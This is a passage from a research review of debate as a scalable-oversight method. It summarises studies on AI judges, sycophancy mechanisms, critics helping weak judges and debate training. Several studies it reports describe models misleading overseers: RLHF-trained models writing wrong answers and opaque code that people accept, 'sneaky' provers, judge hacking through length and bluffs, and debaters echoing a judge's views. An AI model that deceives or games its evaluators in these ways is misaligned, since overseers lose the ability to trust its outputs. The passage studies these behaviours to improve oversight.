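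Such a count would not show how comprehension affects verdicts, since people who follow an argument well may also know more about the subject. The experimenter could give a random half of the judges a glossary or more time to reread, to make the arguments easier to follow. If those judges showed better comprehension and accuracy than the other half, that would be good evidence that understanding helps. Comprehension might also rise while accuracy fell, as McGuire's model of persuasion allows.

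Experiments would also need to vary the debaters' skill separately. Each case could have a plain version and a polished version, and independent readers could confirm that both make the same points. Judges would see both versions used for true answers and for false ones, and half the judges of every question would read the speeches in reverse order. The difference in votes between the two versions would measure what skill adds. Another group could read a neutral list of the facts the debaters mention, to show how much of the benefit comes from information alone, and a further group could answer twice without reading anything.

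An experiment needs about 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between judges who are right 60 per cent of the time and judges who are right 70 per cent of the time. The main debate group in Carro and colleagues' study had only 92. Some judges would also have to skip the comprehension test, because it requires writing out an argument, which makes people think harder about it and could change how they vote.

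## Experiments with AI judges

Experimenters can test an AI judge's comprehension in the same ways as a person's, but with an AI judge they can keep the test from influencing the verdict. They can give the same transcript to two copies of the model, question one about the arguments, and ask the other only for a verdict.

Skill at arguing is poor evidence of comprehension. De Wynter and Yuan found in 2025 that language models could hold coherent debates and often swayed the people who took part or listened. But the models could not show that they understood the deeper structure of such dialogues when asked about it.

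Researchers can also look inside a persuaded model for traces of its original answer, a test nobody could perform on Ruth or Joan.

### What a persuaded model still represents

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every word as a list of numbers, called activations, and has components called attention heads that copy information from one word's list to another's. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from the activations. They can also switch off a head, or replace its output with what it produced on a different text, and see whether the model's answer changes.

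Suppose a user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the model agrees. It may have failed to detect the error, or detected it and agreed anyway. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied twelve models with published weights to find out which happens. In every model, many of the attention heads that reacted most to a false statement on its own also reacted most to a user's false belief. Switching off these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small model, raised its agreement with false beliefs from 28 to 81 per cent. Its accuracy on isolated statements hardly changed, from 69 to 70 per cent.

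Pandey concludes that the models detect the error and agree anyway. The Gemma result also suggests that the signal normally helps a model resist, since Gemma gave in almost three times as often without it. The unchanged accuracy is less informative for some other models. Qwen3-8B scored 50 per cent both with and without the shared heads, which is no better than guessing if half the statements were true.

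In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report a result that seems to conflict with Pandey's. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong opinion, and the models agreed with the opinion 64 per cent of the time on average. They then worked out which answer a model would have given had it stopped at each layer. Llama 3.1 8B came to prefer the right answer in its later layers when it saw no opinion, but it never developed a strong preference for that answer when the opinion was included, so there was no original answer to find.

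Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, help to reconcile these results. In the same Llama model, they found that the user's opinion starts to affect processing around layer 12, but the model only begins to retrieve an answer at layer 17. The attention heads that retrieve the answer then carry whichever answer the model goes on to give. Reading off an answer at each layer cannot reveal information that is not yet in the form of an answer. A model may therefore represent the user's claim as false without having retrieved the true alternative.

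The users in these experiments mostly stated an opinion without giving reasons. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, used passages closer to a debater's speech, which argued for a wrong answer through logic, appeals to credible sources or appeals to emotion. They examined questions that a model answered correctly without the passage and wrongly with it. A few attention heads that copy whichever option they attend to accounted for much of the change. Earlier heads picked up keywords from the passage and steered these copying heads towards the option it promoted. In Llama 3, restoring only where one of these copying heads attended raised the probability of the right answer by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 47 for restoring the head's whole output.

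This kind of persuasion seems to require little comprehension, because keywords can redirect the heads whether or not the passage's reasoning is coherent. But the models had to reply with a single letter, and a judge that writes out its reasoning before voting may respond differently.

A probe inside the persuaded models could still distinguish the right option from the promoted one. Sun and colleagues then trained a small correction to the heads, which raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points. These results don't show that the models still represented their original answers as true, because the probe may have learned only which option the passage promoted. Every passage promoted a wrong answer, so a correction that made the model less likely to choose any promoted option would also have scored well. That correction would be useless in a debate, where somebody promotes each answer.

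In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) asked 50 models to judge pairs of answers chosen so that the worse one looked better, for example because it was longer. The models' verdicts agreed with human labels only 46 per cent of the time, while a probe trained on their activations agreed 85 per cent of the time. However, always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 80 per cent on these pairs. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe scored 69 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

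The judges' activations therefore contained some information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram show that a probe can decode this information and that editing activations can change a verdict, but they do not claim to have shown that the judge used the information to reach its verdict.

The probe's advantage also disappeared on some benchmarks. On JudgeBench, a set of answers to hard questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding, probes and verdicts were both right about 54 per cent of the time. If a judge cannot work out which answer is right, there may be nothing in its activations for a probe to find. Developers want to use debate for questions this hard, so they cannot count on a probe to correct the verdict of a judge that failed to understand the case.

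Models' tendency to agree with a user may be less of a problem in debate than in conversation, because a debate judge hears two other parties disagree. Wang and colleagues found that models gave in less often to "They believe" than to "I believe". *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports that models also resisted persuasion more when they took the position of an outside observer. But the models' judgments about which arguments would change someone's mind matched only slightly with what had changed people's minds. The models gave more weight to signs of credibility and less to novelty and emotion. Researchers therefore cannot assume that an argument that persuades an AI judge would persuade a person, or the reverse.

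### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had weak AI models judge stronger ones. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On some of those tasks, judges did no better with a debate than when they answered alone. The study did not establish what distinguishes the cases where debate helps.

Elasky and colleagues proposed an answer based on experiments with five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model wrote a solution and argued for it, while a critic, another copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed. Both spoke at the same time, for two rounds, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy, where the judge heard the same kind of advocate but no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles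 of ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring from a few examples the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

The judges were scored by macro-F1 because a judge that approves everything can still have high accuracy. If 74 per cent of solutions are correct, a judge that approves them all is 74 per cent accurate. Its F1 score for correct solutions, which combines the share of its approvals that are right with the share of correct solutions it approves, is 0.85. Its F1 score for incorrect solutions is 0 because it never rejects one. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, here about 0.43.

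The table shows how much adding a critic raised each judge's macro-F1. The last two columns give the percentage of correct verdicts in which the judge worked something out for itself instead of only summarising what the speakers said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Each solves alone | Gain from critic | Checked, no critic | Checked, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
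| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 63%, 13% | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grids | 61%, 29% | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Of the five changes, only the gains in the top three rows are statistically significant. A simpler prompt for the judge cut the first gain to 7.3 points, mainly because the judge then did better without a critic. Elasky and colleagues regard 7.3 as the safer estimate for that pair.

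Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before. A critic could name an input on which the program failed, or an example grid that the proposed rule got wrong. The judge could then test that one case without solving the whole problem, as the designers of debate had hoped. A second independent consultant, which gave the judge more advocacy but nothing that challenged the solution, did not provide the same benefit on the programming problems.

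According to Elasky and colleagues, the critic has to offer the judge a usable advantage. This requires the critic to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The critic's advantage was the difference between its macro-F1 and that of a judge who saw only the problem and the solution. The critic was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pair and only 0.7 points better in the pair with Qwen3-4B. Critics in all five pairs could check solutions better than they could write them, so this ability did not indicate which critics would have an advantage over their judges. The debaters solved 60 to 74 per cent of the problems, but scored 76 to 91 per cent when assessing solutions.

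The judges that benefited were already checking nearly everything before a critic was added, so their improvement must have come from what the critic gave them to check. In the other two pairs, the critic seems to have replaced the judge's own checking. When the judge saw only the opening statements, adding a critic lowered the share of checked verdicts from 67 to 16 per cent for gpt-oss-20B and from 61 to 25 per cent for Qwen3-4B. These judges treated the critic's disagreement as testimony. In the hospital debate, such a judge would write that Bob disputes the charge of misgrading but would never open the table.

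These figures come closer to measuring comprehension than anything in the recent experiments with people. A judge that reruns a program on the critic's input must have understood the criticism and what would settle it. But for the programming problems, the researchers reviewed only about 20 transcripts for each kind of verdict, so the fall from 67 to 53 per cent could easily be due to chance, though the larger falls could not. The figures also leave out wrong verdicts, so they cannot show whether judges who checked were right more often than those who did not.

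The judges may have been copying the critic. In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 after hearing the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own, and copying would have produced an exact match. The high rate of checking is evidence against copying, but the best test would be debates in which the critic was wrong. The most revealing of these, in which the critic invented an objection to a good solution, were rare because critics usually erred by endorsing a bad one. Nobody had assigned these critics a side or trained them to win, so the judges had little practice in resisting a well-made false objection like Alice's.

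Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairs, judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time. One independent criticism was enough, and it takes less work to produce than a full debate. This may be because a failing input or a mismatched grid leaves little to argue about. A dispute about who graded South's patients might need several turns to reach a fact that the judge could check. The result also doesn't show whether rebuttals matter in training, where debaters might argue differently if they expect a reply.

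Elasky and colleagues present their condition as a hypothesis because five pairs are too few to establish it. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were both present in three pairs and both absent in two, so it is unclear whether either is enough alone. General ability may explain both the advantage and the checking, since debate helped the most capable pairs. Carro and colleagues similarly found that most weaker AI judges gained little from debate.

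### One advocate or two

A judge can be hard to persuade because it has understood both cases and formed its own view, or because it cannot tell a good case from a bad one. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) describes an experiment on legal disputes that helps separate these explanations.

They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, so competent lawyers could reasonably disagree about the answer. Four models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides of every case. The researchers then drew arguments at random, always by two different advocates, and asked 20 versions of AI judges who should win. Because each advocate was equally likely to get either side, a judge who ignored the arguments should have let each advocate win about half the time. If $m_1$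 and $m_2$ are the numbers of wins for two advocates in $n$ cases, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

$$p_2=\frac{|m_1-m_2|}{2n}$$

Every judge favoured some advocates over others. When the most unequal pair met, the stronger advocate won 63 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. Averaged over all pairs, the favoured advocate won 58 to 70 per cent of the time. These averages slightly exaggerate the effect because they count any departure from an even split, including those due to chance. With about 100 cases per pair, a judge that tossed a coin would seem to favour one advocate by 54 to 46.

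By this measure, some of the smallest models seemed as hard to sway as the largest. Suttle and Lillis suspected that these small models could not tell the arguments apart, and ran further tests. In one, they reversed the order of the parties and arguments in cases between the strongest and weakest advocates. In another, each judge decided a case from the facts alone, then decided it again after reading a single argument for the side it had ruled against. The table shows a selection of judges.

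| Judge | Average wins of favoured advocate | Verdict changed when order reversed | Verdict changed by one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more thinking | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 70% | 26% | 93% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5-nano looks slightly less persuadable than GPT-5.1 when judging between two advocates, but it changed its verdict about five times as often as GPT-5.1 when it heard only one. Reversing the order of the two arguments changed GPT-5-nano's verdict in 58 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choice. It probably found both arguments convincing and chose between them more or less at random. A judge that isn't swayed by a skilled advocate therefore hasn't necessarily understood the argument.

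Qwen3-32B was swayed a great deal whether it heard one side or both, so it apparently could recognise the stronger argument but had little judgment of its own to weigh against it. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed their verdicts less often when they heard only one side, which suggests that they stayed steady between two advocates because they had views about the case. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 is a small model that does not fit the pattern. It had a consistent preference in most of the disputes, and Suttle and Lillis think it may really be harder to persuade than the 32-billion-parameter version.

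Who presented an argument also affected the verdict. In a variation of the one-sided test, the judge saw its own earlier decision, followed by a user's message containing the opposing argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then changed its verdict in 55 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when it read the argument without its earlier decision. For Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking, the figure rose from 29 to 88 per cent. The same advocate produced the arguments in both conditions, so better understanding is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to a learned tendency to agree with users, which has less effect when there are two parties and no single user to please.

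Rahman and colleagues found a similar weakness in AI judges assessing claims about COVID-19 and climate change. The accuracy of GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B rose more with a consultant who was right than with a debate, but fell much lower when the consultant was wrong. Debate reduced both effects, especially for Qwen.

The legal cases had no agreed right answer, so favouring an advocate was not necessarily a mistake, since a better advocate may have found a better argument. To test whether legal substance affected the judges' decisions, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argued, with a summary of the arguments used in the real case, against a copy of itself that had not seen the summary. The advocate with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, so legal substance had some influence, but the margin was usually small.

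It is less clear that the AI judges had a good standard of skill. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was better in only 100. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate overall, as the AI judges did, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The AI judges evidently responded to something the graduates did not notice or did not value.

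### Debaters who may change their minds

If a weak judge cannot compare two opposing cases, letting the debaters settle their disagreement may work better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 620 expert-level questions in science and other subjects, chosen because two strong models had given different answers, one of them right. In debate, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depended, and either could adopt the other's answer after each turn. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then gave the verdict.

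Judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time after the cooperative exchanges and 49.2 per cent after debates. The difference was largest for Gemma judging one pair of debaters on graduate-level science, where accuracy was 74.3 per cent after cooperation and 46.8 per cent after debate.

Debate did badly here. A judge who knew that one of the two answers was right and tossed a coin would have scored 50 per cent. Judges who read separate advice from the two models, which did not respond to each other, scored 57.0 per cent, and judges did worse than this when the models debated. On the hardest set of questions, one pair of models also did worse when cooperating than when giving separate advice.

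The cooperative exchanges do not show that weak judges understood more. The models reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then adopted the agreed answer in 605 cases out of 607. Jiang and colleagues express the judge's accuracy in a way that simplifies to

$$\text{accuracy}\approx P(\text{agree on the right answer})+q\,P(\text{still disagree})$$

where $q$ is the chance that the judge picks the right side of an unresolved disagreement. In a debate the models always disagree, so accuracy depends entirely on $q$. If they disagree in only 4 per cent of cases, raising $q$ from a half to 1 improves accuracy by just 2 points. Cooperation helps a weak judge by leaving it very little to judge.

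This also explains why a stronger judge might do better with debate. Jiang and colleagues ranked judges by how well they answered the questions alone. Cooperation was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the stronger ones. These comparisons used one pair of debaters and 367 questions, so differences of about 3 points could be due to chance. The advantage of cooperation for weak judges is better supported, because it appeared in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, debaters and questions.

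The benefit depends on the debaters' honesty and ability. Always siding with the stronger model in each pair would have been right 64.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the judges were after the cooperative exchanges. When the models agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost always accepted it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. This leaves out the risk that both models tell the same lie, which led Irving and colleagues to prefer competition. A judge that accepts whatever the models agree on would have no way to detect such a lie.

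## Debaters trained or selected to persuade

Most of the debaters in these experiments had not been trained to win. When developers use debate for training, they reward debaters for persuading the judge, so the debaters become more persuasive. The judge becomes more accurate if this training strengthens true cases more than false ones, and less accurate if it does the reverse. If it strengthens both equally, the same side keeps winning.

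### Selecting the most persuasive argument

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of more persuasive debaters in debates about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. They made the debaters more persuasive by selecting among their arguments, without training them. A model wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and another model, which also had not read the story, picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. Researchers call this best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of versions.

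They then held a tournament between 20 debaters and gave each an Elo rating, the measure of skill that chess players use. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win this share of their debates:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent wins 64 per cent of the time, and one rated 200 points above wins 76 per cent. Because ratings depend only on wins, a debater could earn a high rating by arguing well for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues therefore also gave each debater separate ratings for arguing for right answers and for wrong ones.

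Debaters had higher ratings when they defended the right answer, and the difference grew with their overall skill. When two copies of one model debate each other, their overall skill cancels out and only this difference remains. A difference of 200 points would make the judge right 76 per cent of the time, the same accuracy the best AI judge reached with the strongest debaters. Without a debate, that judge was right 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

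In consultancy, selection had the opposite effect. It helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made these models good at defending right answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones. But the debaters were the same kind of models and had the same room to improve, so having an opponent must have made much of the difference. The human judges in the final test saw only the strongest debaters, so the evidence that judges do better as debaters become more persuasive comes from AI judges.

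Much of the benefit seems to have come from quotations, which software again checked against the story. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges did worse with argument alone than with both argument and quotations, and best with quotations alone. On balance, the debaters' own words therefore helped whoever was wrong. More persuasive debaters also used longer quotations and fewer invented ones, so some of their apparent skill at arguing was skill at finding passages that told the judge something new about the story.

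This kind of improvement depends on the information gap. Khan and colleagues expect that without certified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. Their result is weaker evidence about debates with a capability gap, such as the one about the hospitals.

Selection also favoured longer arguments. Debaters allowed 200 or 300 words got higher ratings than those limited to 100, and AI judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. Khan and colleagues therefore rejected any argument outside a range of 70 to 150 words, so even this favourable result comes from debaters who had to be brief.

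Unlike selection, which can only pick among things a model would have said anyway, training can teach it to say something new. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on the same kind of story question by having them argue against copies of themselves, and judges became more accurate. Earlier training experiments had not raised accuracy significantly.

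### Rewarding approval, truth or clarity

*Empirical Progress on Debate*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes consultancy as the stand-in for RLHF. If the comparison holds, training a single model on people's approval should make its wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

They trained one small model on story questions and another on programming problems. For the stories, they tried two rewards, each from a program trained to predict people's judgments. One program was trained on verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected, and the other on chatbot users' preferences. For the programming problems, a solution earned the reward by passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the way people check code, which is mostly to try a few simple inputs.

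People then judged answers from before and after the training. They had three minutes to judge an answer to a story question, with access to the whole story, and ten minutes to judge a program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that people accepted | Verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar questions | 6.0 points | 41% before, 65% after | 43% before, 59% after |
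| Stories, chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 47% before, 70% after | 41% before, 48% after |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 30% before, 48% after | 31% before, 46% after |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate than before. In the first row, people were wrong more than half the time. People who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not grown careless.

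The trained model defended wrong answers about stories more consistently than the untrained one, which sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, exposing the mistake. In programming, the trained model's wrong solutions had more complicated branching and fewer separate, named parts. People found them hard to read and relied on their own tests, which the programs passed, so the trained model won more approval. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27 per cent of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58 per cent, but people found the fault only in the untrained model's program.

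When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often. But developers can do this only where they know the right answers, and rewarding correctness does not keep explanations readable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded only right answers. The model became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate.

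Kirchner and colleagues then rewarded the solver for writing solutions that were easy to check. In each round, they first trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the solver in two roles. The helpful role was rewarded most for correct solutions that the verifier rated as convincing, and the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that it rated as convincing. They used the sneaky solutions to train the next round's verifier.

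Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people checked them faster and with fewer mistakes. By the end they were as easy to check as before any training, but less accurate than those from the model whose solutions didn't have to be clear. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, though this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Early ones contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound, with a single small flaw.

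The best results came from verifiers much weaker than the solver. Most runs used verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the solver's computing power, and a verifier with only a ten-thousandth made training unstable. When the verifier was as large as the solver, it did not become harder to fool, and the solver's solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues cannot rule out that poorly chosen settings caused this, but they suspect that a solver can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. If so, a moderately weak judge may be useful, because a solver has to write clearly to convince it.

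This method needs known answers to train the verifier, but debate is meant for questions whose answers aren't known. The helpful solutions did show that training a model to write for an AI reader can make its explanations clearer to people, at least when the reader keeps learning from attempts to fool it, whereas in most debate training the judge isn't updated.

### When the winning argument is not the better one

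So far, persuasiveness has meant winning verdicts. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compares it with separate ratings of the arguments' quality.

They used 145 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas, so there were no right answers to score against. They asked four models each question five times, then again in different words, and kept the questions that every model answered consistently. They treated a model's consistent answer as its belief. The models then debated both sides of each question, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

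All four models had higher Elo ratings in debates when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated the ones against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant, and usually as better supported by evidence.

Carro and colleagues suggest that defending something one does not believe may take more elaborate work, as lying does for people. A simpler possible explanation is that Haiku already agreed with the debaters. It chose the same side of a question in 78 to 86 per cent of its verdicts, largely regardless of who was arguing, and the researchers think its own beliefs played a substantial part. Models trained on similar text may share many opinions. If Haiku did share the debaters' beliefs, they would have won when defending those beliefs and lost when defending the other side, even with better arguments.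 A win would then measure agreement as much as persuasion. The two measures also came from different judges, and GPT-5 may have preferences of its own.

When the models could choose a side, they also often gave up their own position and defended the judge's if the researchers had described the judge as having opposing views. They seldom did so when the judge wasn't described. Letting debaters choose their answers means they don't have to defend a falsehood, but it also lets them choose whatever the judge already thinks.

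In nearly every pairing, Haiku also favoured the debater who spoke second and could see the other's latest argument before replying. A critic who reads a finished solution has the same advantage.

### Training the solver and the critic together

In 2026 Kenton and colleagues trained one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, to play both Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic. The frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 67 per cent of the problems itself. Alice solved slightly fewer at first but soon solved more. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results, except in a comparison run where they set the reward.

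They tracked the judge's agreement with the truth by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth:

$$(a-b)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

Here $a$ is the share of right solutions the judge approves, $b$ is the share of wrong solutions it approves, $p$ is the share of all solutions that are right, and $q$ is the share of all solutions the judge approves. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that approves 60 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones scores 0.52. If it later approves 65 right solutions and 25 wrong ones, its score falls to 0.15, although 70 of its 100 verdicts are still correct.

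When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while the judge's agreement with the truth fell steadily. Her accuracy rose to 72.6 per cent and then declined. With Bob, the judge's agreement with the truth stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers produced 77.3 per cent accuracy, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that result and Alice's peak without Bob.

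The two-point difference matters less than what happened after the peak, because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and so cannot stop training at the best moment. But debate also trained more slowly. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable with two players, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. The slower training could explain some of the delay in judge hacking, and training a baseline equally slowly would test this. Kenton and colleagues also concede that their statistics overstate the certainty that debate's peak is higher, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

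The judge's written assessments suggest why Bob helped. Without him, the assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial, as Alice learned to win approval by means unrelated to the mathematics. With Bob, the judge kept working through the solution step by step. Bob's objection to a particular step gave the judge a reason to look at it, even if he did not completely win the judge over.

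Two attempts to make the judge's task easier without an opponent failed. When Alice had to set out her solution in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in ordinary training. The researchers suspect that the format diverted effort from the mathematics. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster reward hacking. Unlike Kirchner and colleagues, the researchers did not use an answer key when rewarding clarity or retrain the judge on attempts to fool it.

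Bob learned to find real gaps in Alice's reasoning and to quibble about the wording of problems. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he rarely conceded, because his reward was 1 minus Alice's. Instructions to argue strongly against Alice produced the same behaviour.

Training a debater to win by telling the truth was harder. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob with the true answers. Bob learned well when they rewarded him for classifying her solutions correctly, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to classify them correctly. This Bob had to support Alice when she was right as well as expose her when she was wrong. Evidently, a debater can learn to recognise the truth more easily than to persuade a weaker judge of it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the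 judge was either too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade.

### What a word limit costs

In all the successful debates, Bob's criticisms had a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, they grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length, which Khan and colleagues had also had to control. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, though Bob could still reason privately at any length.

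A word limit that stops a debater from overwhelming the judge also limits what he can explain, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. A critic with 100 words can point to a wrong step but may not have room to explain a subtle error. In the hospital debate, Bob could cite the footnote in 20 words. He might need several times as many to show Joan, the judge who most needed the explanation, how South could do better with both groups of patients and still look worse overall.

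The collapse without a word limit clearly shows the benefit of having one. The drawback is so far mostly theoretical, since runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words had similar training dynamics and peak accuracy. At 150 words, Bob also became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. But these were competition problems with a single final answer, where one wrong step may be quick to point out. A short limit might do much more harm on questions where a flaw takes a page to explain. Removing the limit would not reveal how much, because Bob would use the extra space to hack the judge. A better test would give Bob more words but reward only the explanations that helped the judge reach the true verdict.

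Letting Alice reply to Bob can also help, though Kenton and colleagues found an advantage only when they weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, training in which Alice could answer Bob did best, followed by training in which she could not, then training without Bob. The arguments themselves were less encouraging, because Bob relied mostly on bluffs and Alice's replies became more forceful. But the judge did pay more attention to mathematical detail when it heard both.

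After training, the developers keep only Alice's first solution. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who attacks the solution as hard as he can, whether or not it is right, and they accept that he may lie. In their view, the judge doesn't have to become wiser, or even be right most of the time, as long as good solutions receive more reward than bad ones. They were still disappointed by how often Bob used emphasis instead of substance.

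### Why the experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues compare their result with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. Wells and colleagues' solver became more accurate, but judge hacking got worse as the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

Both halves of that result can be true. Suppose again that 70 of 100 solutions are right, and that the judge at first approves 80 per cent of right solutions and 40 per cent of wrong ones, so 74 per cent of its verdicts are correct. Then the critic learns to argue that every solution is wrong, and approval falls to 30 per cent of right solutions and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Only 48 per cent of verdicts are now correct, but a right solution still gets three times the average reward of a wrong one, so the solver keeps learning to be right.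 If the critic goes on to win every time, all solutions get zero reward, and the solver can't learn from the rewards which solutions are better. Something close to that may have happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit.

Another of their runs fits this explanation. They instructed both players to mislead a weakened judge. Alice soon stopped following the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Bob kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing him, but Alice's accuracy peaked about as high as it did with ordinary instructions.

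The starting points also differed. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of their easier problems, and the judge could already assess them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (several hundred words), so some of the solver's improvement may have come from learning to work within that limit. On the harder problems, both players still had mathematics to learn.

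In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies scalable oversight, examined whether the critic has to improve at all. For each of 28 problems in programming, grid puzzles and formal proof, they generated 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. They could then select more strongly for winning solutions, winning criticisms or both, and measure how often the selected solution was right.

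Without a critic, selecting programs that the judge liked made the judge more approving and the programs less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Selecting the critic's most damaging criticisms made almost no further difference on average. In a follow-up, much of the benefit came from averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary criticisms. Favouring the harshest criticisms added little, except in programming debates with replies.

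Selection did help on five of the ten programming problems. In those, a good criticism included an input that made the program fail, and finding one was just within the critic's ability. This resembles the condition Elasky and colleagues proposed, that a critic helps when it gives the judge something the judge can check.

One of Arcadia Alignment's own examples shows that the judge does not always check it. A program had to compute the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The simplest failing case is three points in a row, with the walk starting in the middle. The first step reaches one end. Each attempt to reach the other end then takes two steps and succeeds half the time. The correct average is therefore $1+2\times2=5$, but the program's formula gives 6.

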